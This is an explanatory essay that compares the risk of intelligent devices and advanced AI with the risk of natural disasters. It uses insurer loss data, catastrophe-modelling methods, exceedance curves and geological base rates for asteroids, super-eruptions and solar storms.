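# Comparing the risk from intelligent devices and advanced AI with the risk from natural disasters

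## The claim, and what would make it true

Natural disasters are earthquakes, storms, floods, droughts and other natural events that kill people and destroy property. Insurers, governments and the United Nations record the losses, and engineers have built detailed computer models to estimate future ones. Intelligent devices are connected machines or software systems that sense, decide or act with some autonomy, such as a car that brakes by itself or an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. These devices have a much shorter history, but several writers have compared their risks with those of natural disasters, and some expect the devices, or the AI that runs them, to become the greater danger.

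In *We Need to Approach AI Risks Like We Do Natural Disasters*, a Harvard Business Review article, Prashanth Gangu (2018) argued that the risks from intelligent devices "will soon surpass" those of natural disasters in magnitude. Companies, he wrote, were putting tens of billions of connected sensors into industrial robots, safety systems, self-driving cars and refrigerators, while AI algorithms were improving rapidly. He said that relying on so many linked machines made "global-scale shutdowns" possible. For scale, he cited an estimate from Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), that natural disasters caused $330 billion in economic losses in 2017.

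That is the only loss figure in the article. Gangu doesn't estimate losses from devices, in dollars or in lives, or give a date for "soon". He had little to build an estimate from, since he says few companies had formally quantified their revenue at risk or potential liability. He comes closest when he says that insurers' capital, about $700 billion in the United States and hundreds of billions more elsewhere, is too small to cover all the potential losses from a global device disaster. That implies a loss well above $330 billion. But he doesn't say how likely such a disaster is, and a huge loss adds little to the yearly average if it is improbable enough. Insurers have since tried to produce the missing estimate.

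Gangu wrote the article as a partner in the insurance and digital practices of Oliver Wyman, a consultancy, where he advised property-casualty and life insurers. He later became president of a cyber insurer, according to The Insurer's *Corvus adds Prashanth Gangu as president*. One of his recommendations is that insurers offer new products for device failures. None of this makes him wrong, and he knew how insurers handle catastrophes, but he wrote the article to argue for preparing rather than to measure the risk.

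### Risk as a list and risk as a number

Whether one risk surpasses another depends on how we define risk. Many analysts use the definition in Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). Under this definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x) of a description, a probability and a measure of damage, and the risk is the set of all these triplets.

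A hazard, by contrast, is only a source of danger. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and a person who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the Queen Elizabeth runs a small one. In a footnote, they formally define a hazard as a set of pairs, each containing a scenario and its damage, without the probability. By that definition Gangu describes a hazard, because he gives a scenario (the global shutdown) and a hint of its size but no probability. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly distinguishes assessments that compute probabilities and consequences from those that end in an adjective or in the verdict that one risk is "bigger than" another. The claim that one risk "will soon surpass" another belongs to the second group.

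Kaplan and Garrick would not accept a lack of data in 2018 as a reason not to estimate the risk. They use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, and they argue that when data are scarce, only probability is available. So an analyst can put numbers on a device disaster that has never happened. Those numbers will rest on judgement and argument much more than the numbers for hurricanes do, and readers need to know that when the two are compared.

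Most people who compare risks want a single number rather than a list. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives the usual one, probability multiplied by consequences. Adding up those products over all scenarios gives the expected loss, which insurers call the average annual loss when it is calculated per year. Humphreys (2021), in *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling*, calculates the average annual loss for five made-up categories of hurricane. The strongest has a yearly probability of 0.3% and causes a loss of 15 million, so it contributes 45,000 to the average. A Category 2 storm causes a loss of only 3 million but has a yearly probability of 3%, so it contributes 90,000, twice as much as the strongest. The five categories together come to 278,000 a year.

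The average doesn't show how losses vary in size, so modellers also draw an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability of a loss larger than any given size. The return period is one divided by this probability, so a loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded each year is a 1-in-200-year loss. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) warns that this phrase misleads people. It describes a yearly probability, not a 200-year gap between losses. Even a 1-in-1,000-year loss has a 5% chance of occurring within 50 years, and by the same calculation a 1-in-200-year loss has a 22% chance.

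The curve has two versions, and the choice between them matters for devices. Humphreys distinguishes the probability that the year's largest single event exceeds some amount from the probability that the total of all the year's events does. One worldwide shutdown would show up in both curves, but ten thousand small failures of cars, pumps and door locks would barely affect the single-event curve, however large their total.

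An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose hazards A and B each cause at most one loss a year, with the following probabilities.

| Loss in the year | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | – | 20% |
| $10 billion | 50% | – |
| $40 billion | 10% | – |
| $100 billion | 1% | – |
| $600 billion | – | 0.8% |

Hazard A has an average annual loss of (0.5 × 10) + (0.1 × 40) + (0.01 × 100) = $10 billion. For B the sum is (0.2 × 1) + (0.008 × 600) = $5 billion, so A is twice as bad on average.

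The 1-in-200-year loss, which here means the largest loss with at least a 0.5% chance of happening in a year, is $100 billion for A and $600 billion for B. A finance minister who budgets for ordinary years is right to worry more about A, while an insurer that must survive a terrible year is right to worry more about B.

The two exceedance curves cross. The chance of losing $40 billion or more is 11% for A and 0.8% for B, but the chance of losing $200 billion or more is zero for A and still 0.8% for B. Kaplan and Garrick draw a pair of crossing curves to show that two risks can clearly differ even though neither can readily be called bigger. An analyst can rank them by weighting each level of damage and adding up the results, but this involves "a great loss of information". Kaplan and Garrick object to "probability times consequence" for the same reason, since it equates a rare disaster with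 a frequent nuisance.

Ten years of records for Hazard B have a 92% chance of containing no $600 billion event, and averaging such a record would put B's yearly loss at around $0.2 billion, a twenty-fifth of the true figure. Verisk, a firm that builds catastrophe models, warns in *Modeling Fundamentals What Is AAL* of the same problem with earthquakes and other hazards whose average loss depends on rare large events. As UNISDR (2015) puts it, "Most disasters that could happen have not happened yet." Modellers therefore simulate 10,000 to 100,000 years of possible events and average the losses over those years.

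For natural hazards, physics and a long record support the simulation. For devices, the record is short and largely free of giant losses, which gives only limited reassurance. Kaplan and Garrick add an "other" category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and use Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence) to weigh the fact that none has yet occurred. The same reasoning applies to giant losses from devices. If the chance of one were 10% each year, a decade without one would happen only 35% of the time, so such a decade is evidence against that rate. If the chance were 0.8%, as for hazard B, we would expect a decade without one anyway, so it would do almost nothing to rule B out.

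### Four things "surpass" could mean

Gangu's figure of $330 billion suggests that he meant yearly economic loss. In that case, the claim is true if devices cause a higher average annual loss than natural disasters do. But 2017 is a strange benchmark. Munich Re's *Natural catastrophe review* (2018) ranks that year's losses as the second-highest on record, after 2011, the year of the Tohoku earthquake in Japan, and puts them at almost double the ten-year average of $170 billion. Devices could exceed the losses from natural disasters in a typical year with about half the loss that Gangu's comparison implies.

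The level of harm needed to make the claim true also depends on which disaster costs are counted. According to Dawn's *Cost of disasters exceeds $2.3 trillion annually*, a 2025 United Nations report puts direct disaster costs at $180 billion to $200 billion a year for 2001–2020, and the total at over $2.3 trillion once it includes cascading and ecosystem effects. The difference matters a good deal for a shutdown of connected machines, which might destroy no buildings and do most of its damage by stopping work. Comparing that lost work with the direct damage from storms would leave out the storms' own indirect costs.

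Deaths per year need a separate comparison because they don't always rise with financial losses. In 2017, the second-costliest year on record for natural disasters, Munich Re counted about 10,000 deaths, against a ten-year average of 60,000. Hurricane Harvey cost around $85 billion, mostly from flooding in and around a rich city, while the South Asian monsoon killed some 2,700 people and cost $3.5 billion. Devices could therefore cost more than natural disasters while killing far fewer people, or kill more people while costing far less.

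Neither yearly measure is closely related to the probability of a global catastrophe, an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. No event in a reinsurer's annual statistics comes close to that size. The World Economic Forum's *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* (2018), published three months after Gangu's claim, makes a similar-sounding one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The article points out that the US Congress had NASA track large asteroids even though the odds of a collision are around one in 5,000 per century, while the odds of an AGI catastrophe could be one in a hundred or even one in ten.

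That would make AGI 50 to 500 times as dangerous as asteroids, but it would do little to support Gangu's claim. The comparison covers a century, while his figure is for a year. Asteroids are also a small part of what people mean by natural disasters, and an AGI catastrophe differs from widespread appliance failures. The basis is different too, because the World Economic Forum article derives its odds from the pace of research and the strength of expert concern, not from an observed frequency.

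Extinction needs its own comparison, even though it is the extreme case of a global catastrophe and can't be more probable than global catastrophe in general. One hazard might have many ways to kill a tenth of humanity but almost none to kill the last survivors in remote places. Another might rarely cause a catastrophe but kill everyone when it did. The first would be more likely to cause a catastrophe, but the second could be more likely to cause extinction, much as A and B swap places in the table.

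Surveys of worry measure concern and are not evidence on any of these. AI has already surpassed natural catastrophes in one insurer's ranking of business concerns, Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026). AI came second with 32%, up from tenth a year earlier, and natural catastrophes came fifth with 21%. Yet Allianz (2026) attributes the fall of natural catastrophes in the ranking partly to a quiet hurricane season, and notes that they still cost insurers $100 billion in 2025, for the sixth year in a row.

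### Which machines

The term "intelligent device" covers a wide range of technology, which causes much of the confusion in this debate. At one end are the connected devices already in homes, cars and factories. In *Real-World Security and the Internet of Things*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier explained that these devices give the internet "hands and feet", so an intruder who could once steal data can now open a door lock or take control of a car. ITPro's *IoT could cause a worldwide catastrophe, warns Bruce Schneier* lists his three sources of danger as software control, interconnection and autonomy. Cheap hardware stays in use for years without security patches, each new object on a network gives intruders another way in, and machines that act instantly leave people no time to intervene. The article explains well how these devices could cause harm, but it gives no figure for the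 losses.

Unlike intelligent devices, today's AI agents need no sensor or motor. An agent can do harm without any intruder, by giving a wrong answer or taking a wrong action inside ordinary software. According to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Fintech & Financial services*, losses from AI errors often fall between cyber, product liability and professional indemnity policies, leaving it unclear who covers what. This also makes the losses harder to count, because a claims record sorted by policy type may spread them across several lines of insurance.

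The World Economic Forum article was about future advanced AI, more capable than anything now in use. Such AI can't have a loss record yet.

Writers move between these objects without much warning. Gangu starts with sensors in refrigerators and ends with devices that may "set and follow their own objectives", using the word "risk" for the whole range. But evidence about one object doesn't always apply to another. A hacked lock is good evidence that manufacturers neglect patches, but poor evidence about whether a future AI system would pursue its own goals. Likewise, even if somebody could establish a one-in-ten chance of an AGI catastrophe this century, an insurer could infer almost nothing from it about next year's claims for faulty cars. The risks are linked, since a capable AI system could do more harm in a world full of poorly secured machines, but anyone who relies on such a link has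 to argue for it as a separate scenario with its own probability.

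## What natural disasters cost in lives and money

Most of the figures quoted for the cost of natural disasters come from three databases. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, runs NatCatSERVICE. Swiss Re, another large reinsurer, publishes its count in a series of studies called sigma. Researchers and aid agencies mostly use EM-DAT, which the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters at the University of Louvain in Belgium maintains.

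Munich Re estimates disaster costs for its NatCatSERVICE database, which goes back to 1980, by combining reports from government agencies, scientific institutes, insurers and the media with what it knows about each insurance market. The table shows figures from two Munich Re publications, *Climate change presses on* (2026) and *Natural disasters in the first half of 2026* (2026). Overall losses mean direct damage, and figures for the earlier years are in inflation-adjusted dollars.

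| Period | Overall loss | Insured loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $368 billion | $147 billion | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | $224 billion | $108 billion | about 17,200 |
| Ten-year average | $266 billion | $107 billion | 17,800 |
| Thirty-year average | – | – | 41,900 |
| January–June 2026 | $112 billion | $44 billion | 8,200 |

Natural disasters cost somewhat less than usual in 2025, mainly because no hurricane struck the US mainland. Tropical cyclones cost $37 billion worldwide, $69 billion less than their ten-year average. Higher than usual losses from floods, thunderstorms and wildfires partly offset this, so the total for all disasters was only $42 billion below its average. The Los Angeles fires alone caused $53 billion in losses and killed thirty people.

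Two earthquakes that struck Venezuela within minutes of each other on 24 June caused more than a quarter of the worldwide loss in the first half of 2026. Aon, an insurance broker, has the fullest count for the year so far. Claims Journal's *Aon* (2026) puts its totals for January to September at $204 billion in economic losses and $91 billion in insured losses. The insured figure is 3% above the average for this century but far below the $135 billion average of the previous five years, so whether the nine months look normal or very quiet depends on the period used for comparison. A full-year figure for 2026 is not yet available; Munich Re published its 2025 total in mid-January.

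### Why the totals differ

The databases agree best on insured losses, because insurers can add up claims. Carbon Brief's *How wildfires and storms drove insurance losses in 2025* (2026) gives Swiss Re's figure for 2025 as $107 billion, which is almost the same as Munich Re's. For the first nine months of 2026, Aon estimates $91 billion and Gallagher Re, another broker, estimates $92 billion. The gap is larger for 2024, with Swiss Re at $137 billion and Munich Re at $147 billion, and inflation adjustment probably explains only part of it.

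Overall losses are harder to estimate than insured losses because they include damage for which nobody filed a claim. Munich Re puts overall losses from the Venezuelan earthquakes at about $30 billion. Swiss Re's *Rising heat, growing exposure, changing hazards* (2026) puts them at $20 billion. A joint assessment by the Venezuelan government and international bodies found $14.8 billion in damage and losses, according to Semana's *Venezuela habría ocultado miles de muertes tras los terremotos* (2026). Swiss Re puts insured losses worldwide in the first half of 2026 at $42 billion, or about 42% of economic losses, so its economic total must be about $100 billion. That is $12 billion below Munich Re's total, and Venezuela accounts for $10 billion of the difference.

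The databases also use different criteria for including events. EM-DAT lists an event if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led a government to declare an emergency or ask for international help. Swiss Re sets minimum levels of financial loss or casualties for sigma, and raises the financial thresholds with inflation. Sigma can therefore include a hailstorm that wrecks thousands of cars but hurts nobody, which may be missing from EM-DAT. A landslide that kills a dozen villagers can be listed in EM-DAT but be too small for sigma.

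The largest differences between loss estimates come from what each counts as a cost. Munich Re puts losses from the Los Angeles fires at $53 billion. Carbon Brief cites a UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction estimate of $250 billion to $275 billion in total economic losses, about five times as much. The two reinsurers agree that insurers' share was around $40 billion. A loss figure for a device failure that includes lost work is comparable to the UN's kind of estimate, not Munich Re's.

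### The deaths that the reinsurer leaves out

Munich Re doesn't count heatwaves or droughts in any region, which noticeably lowers its financial loss totals. Aon's count for the first nine months of 2026 includes more than $8.5 billion in insured drought losses in Europe, from failed crops and from soil that shrank under buildings. Munich Re put insured losses from all the European disasters it counted in the first half of the year at $7.3 billion.

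The death toll from natural disasters depends heavily on whether it includes deaths from heat. Munich Re's table for the first half of 2026 shows 60 deaths from natural disasters in Europe, but the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, estimates that heat killed more than 5,000 people in Germany alone between April and June. Munich Re's *Lower losses, growing risks* (2026) cites that estimate and describes heatwaves as the natural hazard that now kills the most people.

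The World Health Organization cites an estimate of about 489,000 heat-related deaths a year worldwide for 2000–2019, which is 27 times Munich Re's ten-year average for all the disasters it does count. The two numbers shouldn't be added together, because they are measured differently. Rescue workers and officials count earthquake victims more or less one by one, whereas epidemiologists infer heat deaths by comparing mortality on hot days with what they would expect in milder weather. The heat total also includes deaths on ordinary hot days as well as in record heatwaves, and many of the dead were already old or ill. Anyone who claims that devices will kill more people than natural disasters should say whether they mean more than about 18,000 deaths a year or more than about half a million.

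Insurers leave heat out because it rarely destroys property and mostly costs money by stopping or slowing work. Munich Re cites an OECD study of companies in 23 developed economies in which ten extra days above 35°C cut annual labour productivity by 0.3% on average. For the same reason, a database built like NatCatSERVICE would miss much of the cost of a worldwide device shutdown.

### Why thirty years look deadlier than ten

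The thirty-year average of 41,900 deaths a year is more than twice the ten-year average, and five events can explain the gap. By commonly quoted counts, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2010 Haiti earthquake each killed about 220,000 people, although the Haitian toll is heavily disputed. Cyclone Nargis killed about 140,000 in Myanmar in 2008, and the earthquakes in Kashmir in 2005 and Sichuan in 2008 each killed between 85,000 and 90,000. Together, the five events killed roughly 750,000 people, or 25,000 a year over three decades. Without them, the thirty-year average would be about 17,000, slightly below the ten-year average.

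No disaster in the past ten years was on that scale. The deadliest was the earthquake in Türkiye and Syria in February 2023, which killed nearly 60,000 people. It makes Munich Re's five-year average for deaths in the first half of the year (17,300) higher than its ten-year average (10,700), because Munich Re divides the same earthquake deaths by five instead of ten. Munich Re's review of 2017 gave a ten-year average of 60,000 deaths, largely because that period still included Cyclone Nargis and the Sichuan and Haiti earthquakes.

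Some of the fall in deaths is probably real. When Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in 2025 with winds of nearly 300 km/h, warnings kept the death toll in the region to about 100 by giving many people time to leave. But nobody can yet issue that kind of warning for earthquakes, which caused most of the deaths in the list above. Deaths from natural disasters have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events cause much of the total, so a quiet decade is weak evidence that such events will no longer happen.

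The June earthquakes in Venezuela may already have ended the quiet decade. Munich Re's July table lists 5,500 deaths from them. The government later raised its count to 6,509, but Semana reported in October that it had not been updated since 24 August. El Comercio's *Temblor en Venezuela hoy* still gives an official toll of more than 6,500. A New York Times analysis, republished in Diario de Yucatán as *La cifra de muertos por los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026), concludes that the official toll is probably a considerable undercount.

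The main reason for thinking so is a projection from the US Geological Survey (USGS). Semana describes it as an average of 53,000 deaths, with an 81% chance that the toll exceeds 10,000. La Opinión's *Terremotos en Venezuela habrían dejado más de 53.000 muertos* calls the same 53,000 a median. The difference matters because a few extremely high possible tolls would raise an average but barely move a median. In both cases the figure is a statistical estimate, not a count of deaths. If it is right, these earthquakes alone will add 5,300 deaths a year to the next ten-year average, compared with about 650 under the official toll.

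### How a catastrophe model works

The USGS estimated its figure with a system called PAGER, which, according to La Opinión, combines the intensity of the shaking, the number of people living where the ground shook and the weakness of their buildings. Insurers' catastrophe models work in much the same way, but they simulate many thousands of hypothetical events.

Insurers were slow to rely on such models. Hurricane Andrew devastated south Florida in 1992 and caused losses so far above expectations that, according to Munich Re, the industry had to rethink how often severe storms occur and what they are like. Claims from past storms had been a poor guide to losses because the coast now had many more houses.

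A model starts with an event set, a large catalogue of possible storms or earthquakes, each with a yearly rate. Verisk says it first extends its catalogue to the limits of what is physically possible, then narrows it towards what is probable. One event in the set might be a hurricane with a 1% chance of striking a certain stretch of coast each year.

The next step is intensity, or how strong the event is in each place. Along the storm's path, the model calculates gusts of 50 metres per second near the shore and 35 further inland.

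Exposure is the property in a hazard's path. If each zone has 5,000 houses that would each cost $300,000 to rebuild, the exposure in each is $1.5 billion. Modellers need to know where the houses are and how they were built, and in poor countries they often have to guess. Journalists faced a similar problem in Venezuela, which has no up-to-date census. They estimated that 16 collapsed housing towers had about 5,200 residents, based on 12 residential floors per tower and eight flats per floor, but they couldn't tell how many were at home.

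Vulnerability describes how much damage a given intensity causes. Engineers draw a vulnerability curve for each type of building, using laboratory tests, calculations and past insurance claims. In this example, gusts of 50 metres per second destroy 20% of a house's value on average, and gusts of 35 metres per second destroy 2%. The storm therefore causes $300 million of damage near the shore and $30 million inland, a total of $330 million.

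The model then applies the policy terms to calculate the insured loss. If 60% of owners have insurance and each pays the first $5,000, insurers pay $55,000 for each of 3,000 houses near the shore and $1,000 for each of 3,000 inland. This example simplifies by giving every house in a zone the average damage, whereas real models let the damage vary. The insured loss comes to $168 million, about half of the overall loss.

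The modeller repeats this for every event and assembles the results into simulated years. Verisk's catalogue has 100,000 simulated years. This storm would occur in about 1,000 of them, and the loss in the 500th-worst year is the 1-in-200-year loss.

Errors compound from one step to the next. If the houses near the shore lost 30% of their value instead of 20%, the total loss from the same storm would rise from $330 million to $480 million. Engineers can check their curves for hurricanes against decades of claims. Insurers follow the same steps to model cyber attacks and AI failures, but they have far less data to check their models against.

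### Modelled losses against recorded ones

Verisk uses models to estimate that insured property losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year. Insurers' actual losses in 2025 were about $107 billion, the same as Munich Re's ten-year average. The modelled average is about 60% higher than the recorded one, either because the models overestimate losses or because recent losses have been low by chance.

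Growth in losses explains much of the gap. Swiss Re finds that insured losses have risen by 5–7% a year since 1996, after inflation. The 2016–2025 average of $107 billion reflects conditions around 2020, and five and a half years of growth at that rate would raise it to between about $140 billion and $155 billion. Swiss Re projected $148 billion for 2026 if losses followed their long-term trend. The remaining gap of perhaps $15 billion to $30 billion a year would cover the model's rare, giant events and any differences in what Verisk and Munich Re count. That doesn't seem unreasonable, given how skewed the losses are.

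Verisk's $171 billion is a modelled estimate rather than a measurement. Its 2012 figure was $59 billion, in that year's dollars and with crops included, and the company attributes the increase partly to better methods and to models for more than 20 additional countries and regions. Claims Journal reports that the figure rose by $19 billion in the latest year. Part of that increase reflects changes in the world, and part reflects Verisk's revised view of the risk. Verisk says the fires and thunderstorms of 2025 fell within its modelled range, but almost any year's losses would fall within a wide enough range. Verisk sells these models and Swiss Re sells reinsurance, so both have some interest in keeping their customers worried during quiet years.

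Swiss Re says insured losses could reach $320 billion in a year with major events, more than twice its trend figure and three times the 2025 loss. Recamara (2026), in *2026's calm cat year is luck, not a trend*, reports that the company repeated the warning in September. Carbon Brief's account of the scenario gives no probability, which an exceedance curve would require. The $330 billion for 2017 in Gangu's comparison included both insured and uninsured losses, whereas Swiss Re thinks insurers alone could lose nearly that much in one year. Since insurance normally covers less than half of the damage, the overall loss in such a year could well exceed $600 billion.

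The growth rate also matters for his prediction, because losses from devices have to grow faster than losses from natural disasters to catch up. At 5–7% a year, insured losses from natural disasters double every ten to fourteen years. According to Swiss Re, growing exposure, which mostly means more property in dangerous places, accounts for more than 80% of the increase in weather-related insured losses since 1970.

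### How often the very large ones happen

Yearly totals mix many small events with a few huge ones. For the huge ones, it helps to know the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past.

Seven disasters since 1995 probably caused overall losses above $100 billion each in today's prices: the Kobe earthquake (1995), Hurricane Katrina (2005), the Sichuan earthquake (2008), the Tohoku earthquake and tsunami (2011), Hurricanes Harvey and Maria (both 2017) and Hurricane Ian (2022). This is a rough tally from commonly quoted estimates rather than a single database, and some entries are uncertain. Harvey's losses were $85 billion before adjusting for inflation, which takes them above $100 billion. Maria's losses exceed $100 billion only on the higher estimates. The Türkiye–Syria earthquake would qualify on the Turkish government's assessment but not on the reinsurers'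 figures, and the Los Angeles fires would qualify on the UN's estimate.

Seven events in thirty years is a rate r of 0.23 a year. If such events arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − exp(−5r), or about 69%. Removing Maria lowers this to 63%, and adding the Türkiye–Syria earthquake to the original seven raises it to 74%.

Chance affects the estimate more than these arguments over the list. The same underlying rate could easily have produced four events in thirty years, or eleven. A standard 90% confidence interval around a count of seven gives a five-year probability of 42% to 89%. The true probability for the next five years is probably above 69%, because every year there is more property for a storm or earthquake to hit. Even at 42%, a $100 billion natural disaster is likely enough to be part of ordinary planning.

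Events that kill more than a million people are much rarer, and the count depends heavily on what we call natural. The clearest case in the past century is the 1931 floods in central China, though estimates range from several hundred thousand deaths to almost four million. Disease and hunger killed far more people than the water did. One such event in a hundred years implies a probability of about 5% in any five-year period.

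A looser count would also include the famine in northern China that began in 1928, after a drought, and the Bengal famine of 1943, which followed a cyclone and crop disease. That makes three events, which gives 14%. But war and government policy did much to turn those bad harvests into mass death, and many historians would object to calling the Bengal famine a natural disaster. More than one pandemic in the same period has killed millions of people, but the reinsurers' figures here do not include pandemics.

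Both rates may well be too high for the present. No earthquake, storm, flood or drought has clearly killed a million people since 1943. If the true rate were still three per century, a gap that long would have only about a one in twelve chance. Picking the start date with hindsight weakens this evidence, but it still suggests that food aid, warnings and better government have lowered the risk. At one event per century, the gap would have a 44% chance, so it is almost no evidence against the lower rate. A hundred years of records is also little help in estimating the risk of natural catastrophes that strike once in many thousands of years, which could kill far more than a million people.

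## Rare natural catastrophes and the evidence of human survival

Researchers use geology and astronomy to estimate how often large asteroid impacts, giant eruptions and extreme solar storms occur. Mani (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, calls the geological record humanity's greatest tool for judging natural hazards that are improbable but very destructive. The record is more useful for estimating how often these hazards occur than how many people they would kill, because most of the events in it happened before humans existed.

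### Asteroids

Craters are an older kind of evidence about impacts than telescope searches. Geologists can estimate how often objects of each size have struck an old, stable piece of land by dating its craters. But erosion wears craters away, and most objects fall in the sea. The Moon keeps its craters far longer, but Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, point out that most of the large ones date from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago. They consider telescope searches more important today, and see craters mainly as a way to check whether telescopes are missing a population of large, dark objects.

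Telescope surveys miss some of the objects that could hit us, so astronomers calculate how likely a survey was to detect an object of a given brightness on a given orbit, and scale up the count to estimate the total. Brightness alone doesn't reveal an asteroid's size, because a small pale one can look as bright as a large dark one. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný et al., 2024) uses infrared observations to correct for this, and estimates that there are about 20,000 ± 2,000 near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres and 830 ± 60 wider than a kilometre.

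To turn such a count into a rate, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated five million objects on realistic orbits for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is a chance of four in a billion per object per year. Multiplying by their estimate of 22,800 real objects over 140 metres gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one impact in about 11,000 years. They illustrate the uncertainty by recalculating the rate for two hits (6.0 × 10⁻⁵) and four (1.2 × 10⁻⁴), but chance allows a wider range: a standard 90% interval around a count of three runs from one impact in 40,000 years to one in about 4,000. Two other recent estimates, both of one impact in 25,000 years, fall inside that interval.

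Larger objects hit less often. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) gives a flux of objects over 420 metres that implies one impact in roughly 160,000 years. Its figure of one event in 4,620 years refers to close passes like the one the asteroid Apophis will make in 2029, not impacts. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) cite estimates of one impact in 500,000 years for objects of at least a kilometre and one in six million years for objects of at least five kilometres.

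One impact in 500,000 years is a chance of one in 5,000 per century, the same odds the World Economic Forum article gave for an asteroid collision. The present risk is smaller. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) reports that astronomers have found more than 90% of the large near-Earth objects and that none of them is on course to hit Earth. The chance of an impact from those still undiscovered is therefore nearer one in 50,000 per century. The risk from comets that come from the outer solar system is less certain because astronomers know less about them, and a comet can carry nine times the energy of an asteroid of the same mass.

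An impact could kill nobody or almost everyone, depending on the object's size and where it lands. An object 140 to 200 metres wide might fall in an ocean and kill nobody, while one near 200 metres has a small chance of affecting a million people if it hits a crowded region. Much larger impacts would raise enough dust to dim the sun and ruin harvests worldwide. Researchers disagree about whether a one-kilometre object could do this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that impacts severe enough to disrupt photosynthesis occur about once every 15 million years. Nugent and colleagues decline to give an average number of deaths because it would hide the rare impacts that could kill almost everyone.

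### Very large eruptions

Volcanologists estimate how much material an ancient eruption produced by mapping the thickness and extent of its ash, and they date the ash by radioactive decay. Ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica also contain layers of volcanic sulphur, some from eruptions whose ash nobody has found. Both records are poorer for older eruptions.

A super-eruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material, about 2,000 times as much as the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, the Icelandic volcano that closed airports across northern Europe. In a 2018 study cited by Baum, Rougier and colleagues estimated the rate of super-eruptions at 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list this figure alongside a 2004 estimate of one every 1.1 million years.

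The count of known eruptions favours the higher rate. Baum names four in the past 100,000 years that reached the threshold: Toba in Indonesia, Taupo in New Zealand, Aira in Japan and Atitlán in Guatemala. At the 2004 rate, the chance of four or more in that time would be about three in a million. Part of the disagreement may come from the definition, since all but Toba only just reach the threshold. A count of four gives a 90% interval of one super-eruption every 11,000 to 73,000 years, without allowing for eruptions whose deposits have disappeared.

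Most of the global damage from a super-eruption would come from sulphur in the upper atmosphere, which blocks sunlight for months or years. Most deaths would probably result from failed harvests far from the volcano. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, which ejected very roughly a tenth of the mass of a super-eruption, killed 70,000 people or more by commonly quoted counts, many through hunger and disease.

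The Toba eruption, about 74,000 years ago, was ten times the size of the smallest super-eruption. Some researchers once thought that it nearly wiped out humanity, and in one climate model it cooled the world by 8 to 17°C. Later evidence suggests that its effects were milder. Modelling from 2021 found cooling of less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived, and archaeologists found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time. This evidence doesn't rule out a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery, and nobody knows how many people died.

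### Solar storms

The sun sometimes throws out clouds of magnetised gas. When one reaches the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field and drives electric currents through long wires. The best-known of these storms is the Carrington event of 1859, which disrupted telegraph systems, and researchers have found that a storm in 1921 was about as strong. Baum collects three estimates, which put storms of that size at once in 100, 150 or 500 years. The researchers who made the 150-year estimate warn that none of the three may apply if the Carrington event came from an unusual process in the sun.

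Trees and ice preserve a longer record, because high-energy particles from the sun create radioactive atoms in the atmosphere that end up in both. This record shows more extreme events in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE, or roughly one per thousand years. But the atoms are evidence of the particles, not of the magnetic disturbance that harms power grids, so they are only a rough guide to what such an event would do today.

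People on the ground would feel almost nothing from a Carrington-size solar storm. Any deaths would result from the loss of electricity and the systems that depend on it. Some studies estimate up to trillions of dollars in damage and several years of recovery, but other estimates differ widely, and Baum found no studies that examined whether civilization could collapse.

The table converts these rates into chances per century.

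| Event | Average gap | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 140 m | 11,000–25,000 years | 0.4–0.9% |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 500,000 years | 0.02% |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 6 million years | 0.002% |
| Super-eruption | 17,000 years | 0.6% |
| Carrington-size solar storm | 100–500 years | 18–63% |

These are the chances of the physical events. To get the chance of a global catastrophe, we would have to multiply each by the probability that the event kills a tenth of humanity. For super-eruptions and large asteroids, that probability is mostly guesswork. For extinction, we can avoid relying on such guesses.

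### The survival bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't try to add up the extinction risk hazard by hazard, since each probability is very uncertain and the list might leave out something nobody has thought of. They start from the fact that humans are still here. The fossils of modern humans that they use are about 200,000 years old. Suppose that all natural causes together have a constant yearly chance p of wiping us out. The chance of surviving 200,000 years in a row is then

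(1 − p)^200,000 ≈ e^(−200,000p)

If p, the annual probability of natural extinction, is 1 in 14,000, the exponent is −14.3 and the chance that humanity would have survived this long is about 0.6 in a million. If p is 1 in 87,000, the exponent is −2.3 and the chance is one in ten. The paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

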